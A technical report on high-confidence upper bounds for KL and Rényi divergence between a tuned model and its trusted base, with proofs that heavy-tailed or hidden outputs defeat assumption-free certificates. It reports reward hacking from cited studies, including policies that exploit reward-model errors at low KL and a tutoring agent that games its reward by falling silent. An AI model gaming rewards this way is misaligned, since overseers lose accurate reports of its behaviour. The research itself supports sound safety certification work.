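# High-Confidence Upper Bounds on Divergence from Samples When Log Density Ratios Are Heavy-Tailed

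## What is being certified, and from what data

A divergence measures how far one probability distribution departs from another. An upper confidence bound on a divergence is a number, computed from a finite sample, that is at least as large as the true divergence with a stated high probability. In AI safety, a developer usually wants such a bound after further training a base model they trust. The developer argues that the new model's outputs follow nearly the same distribution as the base model's, so the new model will almost never do anything the base model almost never does. The developer therefore needs a number for "nearly", and generally has only a sample from which to compute it.

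### The log ratio and the divergences built on it

Let P be the output distribution of the system under certification and Q the output distribution of the trusted base. An output x is a whole response, such as the full text a language model writes in reply to a given prompt, and p(x) and q(x) are its probabilities (or densities, for continuous outputs) under P and Q. The log density ratio, or log ratio for short, is

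L = ln( p(x) / q(x) ), for an output x drawn from P.

L is measured in nats, the unit of natural logarithms. An output with L = 10 is about 22,000 times as likely under P as under Q, and L is negative for outputs that P produces less often than Q. L+ is the positive part of L, and L- is the size of its negative part. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(P‖Q), is the mean of L under P, which equals the mean of L+ minus the mean of L-.

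Here is a toy system with only four possible outputs.

| Output | p | q | L | p × L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| answers | 0.50 | 0.60 | −0.18 | −0.091 |
| asks a question back | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| refuses | 0.19 | 0.099999 | 0.64 | 0.122 |
| leaks a password | 0.01 | 0.000001 | 9.21 | 0.092 |

The last column sums to a KL of about 0.12 nats. This is small for a system that leaks a password ten thousand times as often as its base does, because the leak happens in only one output in a hundred and KL weights each output's log ratio by how often P produces that output.

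Rényi divergences weight large ratios more heavily. For an order α above 1,

D_α(P‖Q) = 1/(α − 1) × ln Σ p(x)^α q(x)^(1−α).

At α = 2, the leak contributes 0.01² / 0.000001 = 100 to the sum and the other three outputs together contribute about 1.08, so D₂ = ln 101.08, or 4.6 nats. KL is the limit as the order approaches 1. Order infinity is the log of the largest ratio, here ln 10,000 = 9.2 nats, known in the minimum description length literature as the worst-case regret of coding with Q instead of P. *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (2012) proves that the divergence never falls as the order rises. For this pair of distributions, it is 0.12 nats at order 1, 4.6 at order 2 and 9.2 at order infinity, because higher orders put more weight on the leak.

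### What the confidence refers to

An upper confidence bound U is a function of the sample for which

Pr( U ≥ KL(P‖Q) ) ≥ 1 − δ.

The probability is over the draw of the sample. If a developer drew fresh outputs and recomputed U a thousand times at 99% confidence (δ = 0.01), she should expect U to fall below the true divergence at most about ten times. For the one sample she has, U is either above the divergence or below it, and she cannot tell which.

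The 99% confidence applies to U as a bound on the average log ratio, not on the log ratio of the next output, which may be far higher. In the toy system, U = 0.2 would be a correct bound on KL even though one output in a hundred is a leaked password with a log ratio of 9.2.

Every bound also holds for a particular class of distributions. A bound is distribution-free if it holds for every P, whatever the tail of L. No useful distribution-free upper bound on KL exists, because outputs too rare to appear in the sample can still make KL large. Some weaker measures do have such a bound, including the hockey-stick divergence (the total amount by which P exceeds γQ, over the outputs where it does). Bounds on KL therefore need an assumption, and much of the subject is about which assumptions a developer can defend.

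### Three kinds of access

In the main case, the developer can compute both p(x) and q(x) at every sampled output. Language models allow this because the log probability of a text is the sum of the log probabilities of its tokens (the word fragments a model emits one at a time). One pass of the text through each model therefore gives L exactly. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) uses this setting. Its agent does not know how the world will respond to an action, but it knows the exact probability each candidate policy gives to each action. If the agent caps p/q at β everywhere, KL is at most ln β, and no sampling is needed.

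p(x) must be the probability that the deployed system emits x, including the effects of its sampling temperature and any output filter. If the system writes hidden reasoning before its answer, the token probabilities give the joint density of the reasoning and answer. The density of the answer alone is harder to compute because it is a sum over every line of reasoning that could have led to that answer. The developer can instead bound the KL for the reasoning and answer together. Discarding part of an output never increases KL, so this upper bound also holds for the answer alone.

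Sometimes she can compute q but not p, because P is a deployed pipeline of models and tools whose probabilities are intractable. KL is then the average of ln(1/q(x)) under P, which she can estimate from the sample, minus the entropy of P, which she cannot get from the sample. The entropy of a discrete distribution is never negative, so dropping it leaves a valid upper bound, but one too loose to be useful. If ln(1/q(x)) averages one nat per token, the bound for 1,000-token texts is 1,000 nats. She is worse off if she can compute p but not q, because a sample from P doesn't limit how small q can be at the sampled points.

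When only samples from P and Q are available, their densities are unknown. Long texts almost never repeat, so counting repeats doesn't help. Instead, people train a classifier to tell the two samples apart and convert its scores into a divergence estimate. The conversion usually relies on the Donsker–Varadhan formula, which says that KL(P‖Q) is the largest value of E_P[f] − ln E_Q[e^f] over all functions f. Any particular f, including the best one found in training, therefore gives only a lower bound on the true KL, while a safety argument needs an upper bound.

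### From a divergence to the probability of harm

*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard reason for using KL. If an outcome is impossible under the base policy, it stays impossible under any policy at finite KL from it, and making an outcome likely when it is unlikely under the base requires a large KL. Total variation distance (the largest gap between the probabilities that P and Q give to any event) lacks this property. The paper proves that an agent constrained by total variation distance alone raises the probability only of actions that are optimal for its reward, which is a problem whenever the reward is wrong.

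How expensive it becomes is a short calculation. Take a harmful event A, a set of outputs, and write a = P(A) and b = Q(A). Sorting outputs into just two bins, harmful and not, cannot increase KL, so

KL(P‖Q) ≥ a ln(a/b) + (1 − a) ln((1 − a)/(1 − b)).

The right-hand side equals a ln(1/b) + (1 − a) ln(1/(1 − b)) − h(a), where h(a) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability a. That entropy is at most ln 2, and the middle term is never negative. Hence KL ≥ a ln(1/b) − ln 2, or

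P(A) ≤ (KL + ln 2) / ln(1/Q(A)).

Suppose the KL is 30 nats and the base produces the harm with probability 10^-20, which for practical purposes is never. Then ln(1/Q(A)) is 46.05 and the bound on P(A) is 30.69/46.05, or about 0.67, so a system within 30 nats of this base could produce the harm two times in three. The ln 2 term adds very little slack, since a P that puts probability 0.665 on A and otherwise copies Q has a KL of almost exactly 30. To use KL to push P(A) below one in a thousand, the developer would need a KL of about 0.04 nats. She would also have to use the two-bin inequality itself, because the simplified formula never falls below 0.015 for this Q(A).

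The largest ratio gives something much stronger. If D is its log, then p(x) ≤ e^D q(x) for every output, and summing over A gives

P(A) ≤ e^D Q(A).

When Q(A) = 10^-20 and the Rényi divergence of order infinity is 30 nats, P(A) is at most e^30 Q(A), or about 10^-7. For finite orders α > 1, Hölder's inequality gives P(A) ≤ (e^(D_α) Q(A))^((α−1)/α), which is about 3 in 10,000 when α = 2 and D₂ = 30. If instead the KL divergence is 30 nats, P(A) can be as high as about two in three. A safety case that gives a number of nats without the order therefore leaves out most of what the reader needs.

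All these formulas increase with the divergence, so underestimating it can make the guarantee false, while overestimating it only makes the guarantee weaker. Suppose the true KL is 30. If the developer uses 5, she will claim that P(A) is at most 0.12 when it could be 0.665. If she uses 45, she will claim that it is at most 0.99, which is true but useless. The plain sample average doesn't prevent underestimates, because it comes out low when the sample misses the rare large log ratios. In the toy system, 37% of samples of 100 outputs contain no leak, and their average log ratio is around 0.03, a quarter of the true value.

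### What a correct KL bound leaves open

Even a correct bound may tell the developer little. The best-known negative result concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a reward model on human judgments and then train the language model to score well on it, subtracting a penalty proportional to KL from the base model. The reward model is always somewhat wrong, and developers hope the penalty keeps the language model where the errors are small. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if the reward has a heavy tail under the base model (one that falls off more slowly than any exponential), then for any target M and any ε above zero, some policy has average reward above M and KL below ε.

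The proof scales up the probabilities of all outputs whose reward exceeds a threshold t by the same factor, until they total c/t. This raises the average reward by about c or more, however large t is, while the KL divergence is roughly (c/t) × ln((c/t)/Q(reward > t)). With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the KL divergence approaches zero as t increases. For a tail that falls as 1/t³, with c = 10 and t = 1,000,000, the average reward rises by about 15 and the KL divergence is about 0.0003 nats. If the heavy tail comes from the reward model's errors, the increase in reward is entirely error, and the system is no more useful than its base model. The result also applies to language models because reward depends only on the finished text, so the policy can reweight whole texts by their reward.

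In this theorem the reward is heavy-tailed under Q, which differs from L being heavy-tailed under P. In the numerical case just given, L never exceeds 30 nats. The theorem also shows only that these low-KL policies exist. Kwa and colleagues note that they are one family of high-reward policies among others, and that which policy training produces depends on its dynamics. When the tails are light, a bounded KL does bound the average reward. If error and true utility are also independent, both light-tailed, and utility has no upper limit, weakening the penalty increases utility without limit.

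They then checked which case holds for actual reward models. They scored 30,000 random token sequences with a small model (Pythia 1.4B) and a medium one (Starling 7B-alpha), and had Starling score 16,000 sequences written by Llama 7B-chat. The rewards looked roughly normal, hence light-tailed, except for Starling on random tokens, where the plots were ambiguous. An automated search for high-scoring token strings also failed to find one that would raise the average reward much for little KL. Using the best string it found in 1% of outputs would add 13.35 nats of KL and raise the average reward by only 0.026. This case also illustrates a bad tail in L. The string had a log probability of about −1,340 under the base, so the log ratio would be around 1,335 nats whenever the system emitted it and close to zero for the other 99% of outputs.

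Two reward models, one small and one medium, are limited evidence, but later results on newer models are mostly consistent with them. *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (2026) fits a normal curve to the top fifth of scores from an 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model and gets a close match in nine further examples, though the top fifth is much less extreme than the part of the tail at issue. In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) accept that common reward models look light-tailed on ordinary prompts, so they made the tails heavy by raising the size of each reward to the 6th, 8th or 10th power while keeping its sign, which preserves the ranking. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on these rewards and graded it with a stronger reward model not used in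 training. Under a KL penalty, the stronger model's score rose and then collapsed as the divergence grew. Under Rényi penalties of order 2 to 10, it mostly rose and levelled off. They saw a similar contrast when the heavy tail came from an attack that searches for nonsense token strings that the reward model overrates. Some of the stability may come simply from a stronger penalty, since they used the same penalty weight at every order and a Rényi divergence of these orders is never smaller than KL.

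Light tails are not enough either when error and utility are dependent. In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) study best-of-N selection, which draws N answers from the base and returns the one the reward model scores highest. They show that even normally distributed errors can make the result worse than random choice, provided the errors are largest where true quality is lowest. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) finds that wrong answers often have more variable scores than right ones, across 2,878 problem-model pairs. Gui and colleagues also examined 65 pairings of task and reward model. In six of them, all in code generation, answers in the top eighth of scores were correct less often than the average answer to the same prompts. One of the six used a Starling 7B reward model, from the same family as the one Kwa and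 colleagues had measured as light-tailed, and its correctness fell by 0.165 as selection grew.

Best-of-32 cannot make any output more than 32 times as likely as the base model does, so its largest log ratio is at most ln 32, about 3.5 nats, and its KL is smaller still. Those failures occurred within a bound that would be excellent for a safety case. The event formulas give useful limits when Q(A) is tiny, but wrong code is not that rare for the base model. If the base model writes wrong code 30% of the time, a bound of 3.5 nats allows any failure rate.

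The other gap is in Q. Cohen and colleagues point out that developers usually regularise to a model that imitates trusted behaviour, and that KL has no triangle inequality. If a trusted person never does something, and both the imitator and the new system do it with some minute probability, the new system can be arbitrarily close to the imitator and infinitely far from the person. To test how much an agent can do within a small KL limit, they trained one to play a teacher and rewarded it for positive sentiment in the replies of a student played by the Mixtral base model. They capped the agent's total KL from that same base model at 10 or 20 nats over the 256-token conversation. The agent used most of its allowance early, to switch to saying nothing, after which staying silent added little KL. An automated judge preferred the base model's teaching to the 20-nat agent's in 89% of comparisons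 and to the 10-nat agent's in 85%. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real conversation in 22,000 (e^10) looks like that, so they infer that the 10-nat agent was more than 10 nats from the process that generated the training data, though within 10 nats of the model of that process. For a certificate, "trusted" therefore has to describe Q itself, the model whose probabilities go into L.

### The running example

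We will compare methods on the following example. A developer draws 10,000 outputs from a deployed system with a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens. Each output is at most 1,000 tokens long, and she computes both densities for each. The sample average of L+ is 30 nats, and the largest log ratio is 80 nats. She wants an upper bound that holds with 99% confidence.

The calculation above shows why Cohen and colleagues advise practitioners to think in totals. A total of 30 nats is enough for a 10^-20 event to become the usual outcome, even though it is only 0.03 nats per token over 1,000 tokens. The 10,000 outputs she has seen are a tiny fraction of the roughly 10^5107 possible full-length outputs. The largest-ratio formula does not help her as things stand. She has seen a log ratio of 80, so the log of the largest ratio is at least 80, and the formula's upper bound on the probability is at least e^80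 × 10^-20, or about 5 × 10^14, which is useless because a probability cannot exceed 1. For the formula to certify P(A) below one in a million at D = 80, the base would have to produce the harm with probability under 2 × 10^-41, and nothing in the sample rules out a log ratio larger than 80.

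## The two tails of the log density ratio

The developer should worry about large positive log ratios that the sample missed, because very negative ones are rare for every choice of P and Q.

### The lower tail is always light

Take all outputs with L ≤ −t. For each of them p(x) ≤ e^-t q(x), so summing over the whole set gives

P(L ≤ −t) ≤ e^-t Q(L ≤ −t) ≤ e^-t.

The proof assumes nothing about either distribution. In a sample of 10,000 outputs, the chance that any has a log ratio below −13.8 is at most about 10,000 × e^-13.8, or 1%.

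The mean of L- has a limit too. Write r = p(x)/q(x). Outputs with r < 1 are the only ones that contribute, and the mean is

E_P[L-] = Σ q(x) × r ln(1/r), over outputs with r < 1.

The function r ln(1/r) is largest at r = 1/e, where its value is also 1/e. The mean of L- is an average under Q of values no larger than this, so it is at most 1/e, or 0.368 nats. Some pairs come very close to this limit. If P has 1/e times Q's probability on almost everything Q produces, and puts its remaining 63% on outputs Q almost never produces, then L is −1 with probability just under 1/e.

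It follows that

E_P[L+] − 0.368 ≤ KL(P‖Q) ≤ E_P[L+].

So any upper bound on the mean of L+ is also an upper bound on KL, and ignoring the negative part loosens the developer's bound by less than 0.37 nats in 30. The negative part also adds very little noise, because the mean of its square is at most 4/e², about 0.54, by the same calculation with r ln²(1/r).

### The upper tail can have any shape

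Swapping P and Q in the first proof gives Q(L ≥ t) ≤ e^-t, so outputs sampled from the base are rarely much more likely under P than under Q. But the developer samples from P, and P(L ≥ t) has no such bound. For example, if P puts probability one half on a single output to which Q gives probability 0.5 × e^-1000, then about half of the outputs sampled from P will have a log ratio of 1,000.

The only constraint on L is that the mean of e^-L under P is at most 1. This mean is the sum of p × (q/p) over the outputs P can produce, which is the probability Q gives to those outputs. Conversely, any random variable Z for which e^-Z has a mean of at most 1 is the log ratio of some pair of distributions. To build the pair, let P be the distribution of Z, let Q give each value z the probability p(z) e^-z, and put the rest of Q on an output that P never produces. A value of 80 contributes at most e^-80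 to the mean, which can be as large as 1, so the constraint hardly restricts large positive values.

### Four examples

In the simplest example, P and Q are Gaussians with variance 1 and means μ and 0. The log ratio is L = μx − μ²/2, which is linear in x, so L is also Gaussian. Under P, its mean is K = μ²/2 and its variance is μ² = 2K. *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling* (Steinke, 2022) proves that L is Gaussian with variance 2K for any two Gaussians with the same variance. In differential privacy, which limits what a published statistic can reveal about one person, L is called the privacy loss. With K = 30, the standard deviation is 7.7 nats, and the largest of 10,000 log ratios is usually near 60. Only about one in two million samples of that size would contain a value of 80 or more, so the running example does not have this shape.

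If both Gaussians are instead centred at zero and P has a standard deviation σ above 1, then L = (σ² − 1)Z²/2 − ln σ, where Z is a standard normal variable. Because Z is squared, the tail is exponential, and P(L ≥ t) falls by a factor of roughly e each time t increases by σ² − 1 nats. A KL of 30 requires σ ≈ 8.07. One output in nine would then exceed 80 nats and the largest of 10,000 would be around 480, so this distribution does not fit the running example either. The tail is still light by the usual definition, yet the Rényi divergence of order 2 is infinite for any σ of √2 or more.

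The third example keeps a standard Gaussian Q and makes P a standard Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve whose tails fall only as 1/x². The Gaussian's log density falls as x²/2, so L grows like x²/2, and P(L ≥ t) is about 0.45/√t. Every log ratio is finite, so any sample average is too, but the mean of L is infinite. In a sample of 10,000 draws from P, the largest |x| would typically be near 6,400. That draw's log ratio would be about 20 million, which would add about 2,000 nats to the average. Ten times as many draws would typically give an average ten times as large.

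The last example has a finite KL but an infinite variance. Let L take the values 2, 4, 8 and so on, with P(L = 2^k) = 1.83 × 2^(−3k/2). This is a valid log ratio because Q can put its remaining probability of about 0.91 on outputs that P never produces. The terms of the mean are 1.83 × 2^(−k/2), which sum to 4.41 nats. The terms of the mean square are 1.83 × 2^(k/2), which grow without limit. The sample average converges to 4.41, but its typical error shrinks as n^(−1/3) instead of the usual n^(−1/2). Cutting the error by a factor of ten therefore takes 1,000 times as many outputs instead of the usual 100.

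| P against Q | P(L ≥ t) for large t | KL (nats) | Variance of L | Finite Rényi orders above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shifted Gaussian | falls like e^(−(t−K)²/4K) | K | 2K | every finite order |
| Wider Gaussian, σ = 2 | falls like e^(−t/3) | 0.81 | 4.5 | below 4/3 |
| Cauchy against Gaussian | about 0.45/√t | infinite | undefined | none |
| Powers of two | falls like t^(−3/2) | 4.41 | infinite | none |

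The moment-based bound later in the report applies to the case in the last row, since L has finite moments of every order below 1.5, but no bound on KL can help in the Cauchy case.

### Where large values come from in language models

The log ratio of an output is the sum of the log ratios of its tokens. *Sparse but Critical* (2026), which studies how reinforcement learning shifts a model's token choices, uses this identity to show that the KL between whole sequences is the sum over positions of the average next-token KL.

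A sum can reach 80 nats in two ways. One token could contribute all of it, if the tuned model is nearly certain of a token to which the base gives probability e^-80, or about 10^-35. A softmax (the function that turns a model's scores into probabilities) allows this, since a token scoring 80 points below the base's top-scoring token gets at most that probability. A softmax never gives exactly zero, so KL stays finite unless the base's decoding rule removes tokens. The sum can also build up over many tokens. If each of 1,000 tokens is 8% more likely under P than under Q, the total is also about 80 nats.

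The two routes produce different tails. When L is the sum of many small, weakly dependent terms, it is roughly Gaussian, as in the first example. When one choice accounts for most of L, as when Cohen and colleagues' teaching agent switched to silence, the tail depends on how often the system makes such a choice and how unlikely it is under the base. The developer can see which route produced her largest observed value by looking at its per-token log ratios, but these give her no information about outputs she has not drawn.

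Some strings are improbable under the base model at nearly every token. Kwa and colleagues found a nonsense string whose log probability under the base model is about −10 nats per token over 133 tokens. At that rate, a 1,000-token output with probability near 1 under the tuned model would have a log ratio of about 10,000 nats.

In a model with a finite vocabulary and a length limit, L has finitely many possible values, so it has a maximum and cannot strictly be heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues face the same objection for rewards, and they treat a distribution as effectively heavy-tailed if it reaches large enough values and a heavy-tailed curve fits it over its range. The same convention makes sense here, since the maximum may be thousands of nats and a sample will rarely come near it. In Steinke's example, someone publishes k numbers, each with independent Laplace noise (a symmetric distribution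 with exponential tails). The total log ratio reaches its maximum only when all k noise terms are positive, which has probability 2^-k, or about one in a million for 20 numbers.

### What researchers have measured

No published study appears to give the distribution of sequence-level log ratios between a tuned language model and its base. The available figures are averages.

*Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025) reports the KL divergence between two versions of GPT-2, a small 2019 model. Q was GPT-2 fine-tuned on film reviews. P was Q after direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers and here favoured positive reviews. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell took 512 prompts of two to eight tokens, drew 4,000 outputs from P for each, and estimated a KL of 6.76 nats. The standard deviation of the estimate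 was 0.16 with one output per prompt, 0.07 with five and 0.05 with ten.

The shape of L can be roughly checked from these numbers. If 0.16 is the spread of an average over all 512 prompts, the log ratio of a single output has a standard deviation of about 0.16 × √512, or 3.6 nats, around the mean for its prompt. A Gaussian L with a mean of 6.76 would have a standard deviation of √13.52, or 3.7 nats. The close match suggests ordinary outputs behaved much like the shifted Gaussians. It is weak evidence about the far tail, because a sample standard deviation reflects only the outputs sampled. The data also come from one small model and one mild tuning task.

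*Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (2025) measures KL per byte of text across many more models. The median was 0.40 bits (0.28 nats) per byte across 66 pairs of fine-tuned and base models, compared with 0.95 bits for random pairs of the same model type and 2.2 bits for pairs of different types. If the 0.40-bit rate held throughout a 1,000-token answer of about 4,000 bytes, the total would be about 1,100 nats, far above the running example's 30. A median per-byte rate does not determine how L varies from one output to the next.

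### Large values in the sample and large values missing from it

A heavy upper tail harms an estimate in two ways, only one of which can make an upper bound false. Suppose 9,999 in 10,000 outputs have log ratios with mean 30 nats and standard deviation 8, and the remaining one in 10,000 is a string with a log ratio of 5,000 nats. That string adds 0.5 nats to the KL, so the true KL is 30.5 nats.

The string appears at least once in 63% of samples of 10,000. In those samples, the average is about right or too high, and the sample standard deviation rises from 8 to 50 or more. The textbook 99% upper limit, the average plus 2.33 standard errors, is then at least 31.7, which is valid but looser than the developer would like.

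The other 37% of samples miss the string, as some samples from the toy system miss the leak. Their average is about 30, their standard deviation is 8, and the textbook limit is about 30.2, which is below the truth. The limit therefore fails 37% of the time instead of the intended 1%. Nothing in these samples looks odd, and they give the narrowest intervals.

Missing values in the lower tail cause far less error than missing values in the upper tail can. Outputs with log ratios below −13.8 lower the KL by at most 0.000014 nats, whatever P and Q are, so a sample without them overestimates the KL by no more than that.

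An average in Amini and colleagues' experiment may have come out low because of missing outputs. Many training libraries use an estimator, due to Schulman, that adds q/p − 1 to each log ratio. The added term has mean zero as long as P can produce everything Q can, and it makes every term of the average nonnegative. But q/p is e^-L, and a light lower tail for L guarantees only that P(q/p ≥ s) is at most 1/s, which allows infinite variance. The estimator averaged 6.28 where the others gave 6.76, with a standard deviation of 2.54 for one output per prompt. Amini and colleagues attribute the bias to numerical instability and the spread to rare negative reviews, which the model had written often before tuning. Missing outputs would cause the same bias, and the shortfall of 0.48 is about what one would expect if half of Q's probability lay on outputs too rare under P to appear among 4,000 draws.

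More data or a less noisy estimator helps with the large values that appear in the sample. Amini and colleagues' estimator, which uses exact next-token KL, cut the standard deviation from 0.16 to 0.11. A developer needs an assumption to account for large values missing from the sample. Grünwald and Mehta (2016), in *Fast Rates for General Unbounded Loss Functions*, found the same asymmetry in learning theory, where L is the extra loss from predicting with q when the data come from p. The exponential lower tail follows automatically when the set of candidate models contains the true distribution. For the upper tail, they add the witness condition, which requires that whenever a candidate is worse than the best one on average, there is a non-negligible chance of seeing this in a single data point. The condition allows some heavy-tailed losses but rules out a huge loss of tiny probability. The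 developer cannot check the condition from her sample, because the sample probably lacks the outputs that would violate it.

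## Why no assumption-free upper bound on KL exists

A string with probability one in 10,000 made the textbook 99% upper limit fail in 37% of samples. Without assumptions about P, a different formula would not fix this, because any rule for computing upper limits on KL from samples either fails badly for some system or returns infinity almost every time.

### The hidden-mass argument

Suppose U is a distribution-free upper bound on KL at confidence 1 − δ. Let P be any system for which no single output is likely, and let B be any finite number, such as a million nats. The following construction shows that U exceeds B with probability at least 1 − δ over samples from P.

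1. Choose a slice S of outputs with P(S) = ε.
2. Inside S, choose a much smaller set T to which Q gives only a probability τ.
3. Define another system, P′, that agrees with P on every output outside S but puts the slice's whole probability ε on T. T is the hidden mass, which P′ produces rarely and Q almost never produces.
4. Sort outputs into those in T and those outside it. The two-bin inequality gives KL(P′‖Q) ≥ ε ln(1/τ) − ln 2. For a fixed ε this grows without limit as τ shrinks, so pick τ small enough that KL(P′‖Q) exceeds B.
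5. Draw n outputs. With probability (1 − ε)^n none of them falls in S, whether they came from P or from P′. When none does, the two systems produce the same samples equally often, with the same values of p and q at every sampled output, so U also takes the same values equally often.

Since U is valid for P′, the probability that U ≤ B is at most δ under P′. Under P it is at most δ + 1 − (1 − ε)^n, where the extra term accounts for samples that hit S. The construction works for every ε > 0, and the extra term vanishes as ε shrinks, so under P the probability that U ≤ B is at most δ for every finite B. A distribution-free 99% upper bound on KL is therefore infinite with probability at least 99%. A rule that ignores the data and returns infinity with probability 99% and zero otherwise is a valid 99% bound that exactly reaches this limit.

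The result holds even when P equals Q. Every log ratio in the sample is then zero, but U is still infinite 99% of the time, because a system that matches Q everywhere except on a rarely sampled slice would usually produce the same 10,000 zeros.

Assuming only that L has a maximum, or that all its moments are finite, does not help either. If P′ spreads its hidden probability over T in proportion to q, then L equals ln(ε/τ) everywhere on T, and P′ satisfies both assumptions whenever P does. The developer needs a number for the maximum or for a moment.

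### Why exact densities do not help

The developer can compute p and q exactly at each sampled output, so her 10,000 log ratios have no error. But P and P′ have the same densities at those outputs, so the exact values can't distinguish them. The construction moves a slice because mixing a little of T into the whole of P would multiply p by 1 − ε at all other outputs, and the sampled densities of P and P′ would then differ slightly.

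Densities are enough to bound KL when there are few possible outputs. Since probabilities sum to 1, the total of p over the distinct outputs in the sample is the share of P that the developer has seen. In the four-output toy system, this total reaches 1 once all four outputs have appeared, and she can then compute KL exactly. But if texts of 1,000 tokens have an entropy of about 970 nats, a typical output has probability near e^-970, and 10,000 of them cover only about 10^-417 of P.

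She can also run both models on texts of her own choosing, as Kwa and colleagues did when they searched for high-scoring strings. This is worth doing because one bad text can show that a certificate is false. But if the search finds nothing, the hidden outputs may still be among the texts she did not try, and any feasible number of tries is tiny next to 10^5107.

If she has exact next-token probabilities, she can compare the two models' probabilities for all 128,000 possible next tokens at each point in each sampled text, including those not sampled from P, as Amini and colleagues' estimator does. This would expose a hidden string that starts with a token the base almost never writes at that point, but not a system that opens one in 20,000 outputs with a sentence the base writes equally often, and then switches to nonsense. The two models' probabilities match until that sentence ends, and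 a sample of 10,000 outputs has a 61% chance of not containing it.

A bound that assumes ordinary fine-tuning doesn't produce systems like this is no longer distribution-free, because that is an assumption about P. The developer may argue that the assumption holds, and she may well be right.

### How much can hide from 10,000 outputs

A sample of 10,000 outputs has about a 1% chance of missing a set of outputs with total probability 0.00046, because 0.99954^10,000 is about 0.01. If the outputs in that set have a log ratio of 1,000,000, they add 460 nats to a KL that the developer would otherwise estimate at 30 nats. The table gives the same calculation for less probable sets.

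| Probability of the slice | Chance that 10,000 outputs miss it | KL added if L = 10,000 | KL added if L = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00046 | 1% | 4.6 nats | 460 nats |
| 0.0003 | 5% | 3 nats | 300 nats |
| 0.0001 | 37% | 1 nat | 100 nats |
| 0.00001 | 90% | 0.1 nats | 10 nats |
| 0.000001 | 99% | 0.01 nats | 1 nat |

A 1,000-token version of Kwa and colleagues' nonsense string would have a log ratio of about 10,000. To double a KL of 30, a slice of probability mass 0.00046 would need a log ratio of about 65,000. A log ratio of 1,000,000 would take 1,000 nats per token at the same length, which is extreme, but only an assumption about the base can exclude it.

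More data shrinks the slice but doesn't solve the problem. With 100,000 outputs, a sample still has a 1% chance of missing a slice with probability 0.000046, and a log ratio ten times as large there adds the same amount to the KL as before.

### Means, and quantities with a bound on one side only

KL is the mean of L, and means in general have this problem. *Finite Sample Nonparametric Inference and Large Sample Efficiency* (Romano and Wolf, 2000) restates a theorem that Bahadur and Savage proved in 1956 about rules that compute a confidence interval for a mean and must work for every distribution whose moments are all finite. If such a rule is certain to give a bounded interval for even one of those distributions, its worst-case probability of covering the true mean is zero. So for some distributions, a 99% method that always returns a bounded interval will almost always miss the true mean.

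Romano and Wolf point out that the standard methods fail in this way even for data between 0 and 1. Suppose a variable is 1 with probability one in a million and 0 otherwise. In 99% of samples of 10,000, every value is 0. The bootstrap, which estimates sampling error by resampling the data, then resamples only zeros and returns an interval from 0 to 0, which misses the true mean of 0.000001. For any fixed distribution, the bootstrap's coverage approaches its nominal level as the sample grows, but the sample size needed depends on the distribution, and no size is enough for all of them. For data with a known range, Romano and Wolf construct an interval that is valid at every sample size and, in large samples, as short as the usual normal one.

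Bahadur and Savage's theorem rules out both upper and lower confidence limits on the mean of a general distribution, because a sample can miss rare values that are hugely negative or positive. Log ratios always have a light lower tail, so only rare positive values can shift their mean by a large amount. A slice of probability 0.00046 can lower the KL by at most 0.00046 × ln(1/0.00046), or 0.0035 nats, so a lower bound on KL needs no assumption.

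*One-Sided Inference about Functionals of a Density* (Donoho, 1988) studies quantities that a small change to the distribution can raise abruptly but not lower abruptly. KL has this property, and so does the number of modes, or peaks, of a density. A statistician can sometimes say with 95% confidence that a density has at least three modes, but generally can't say that it has at most three, because there could be further peaks too small to show up in the sample. For such quantities, Donoho's method builds a confidence region of distributions close to the sample and reports the smallest value in that region as a lower bound.

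KL can also be bounded from below directly, using the truncated mean, the average of min(L, M). Cutting large values can only lower an average, so a lower limit on the truncated mean is also a lower limit on KL. Suppose the developer fixed M = 100 before sampling. None of her log ratios exceeds 80, so the cut changes nothing and the average of L+ is still 30. Each term lies between 0 and 100, so Hoeffding's inequality, which limits the error of averages of bounded variables, gives an error of at most 100 × √(ln 100 / 20,000), or 1.5 nats, at 99% confidence. After subtracting another 0.37 for the negative part, she can certify with no assumption about P that her system's KL from its base is at least 28.1 nats, but she can't certify any upper limit.

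### Auditors who have only samples

An auditor who can't compute densities is worse off, because even the lower bound is limited by sample size. McAllester and Stratos (2020) proved in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* that if the auditor knows P completely but has only N outputs from Q, any distribution-free lower bound on KL(P‖Q) at confidence 1 − δ is at most ln N with probability at least 1 − 4δ over the samples.

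The proof uses a mixture Q̃ that draws from Q with probability 1 − 1/N and from P with probability 1/N. Then q̃(x) is at least p(x)/N for every output x, so no log ratio against Q̃ exceeds ln N, and neither does KL(P‖Q̃). A valid lower bound can therefore exceed ln N for at most a fraction δ of samples from Q̃. At least a quarter of all samples from Q̃ contain no output drawn from P, and these are distributed exactly like samples from Q. So the bound can exceed ln N for at most a fraction 4δ of samples from Q.

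With 10,000 outputs from the base, ln N is 9.2 nats. To certify a divergence of at least 30 nats, the auditor would need e^30 outputs, or about 10^13. The developer gets a lower bound of 28.1 from 10,000 outputs because she computes q. If she had Q̃ in place of Q, all her log ratios would be at most 9.2.

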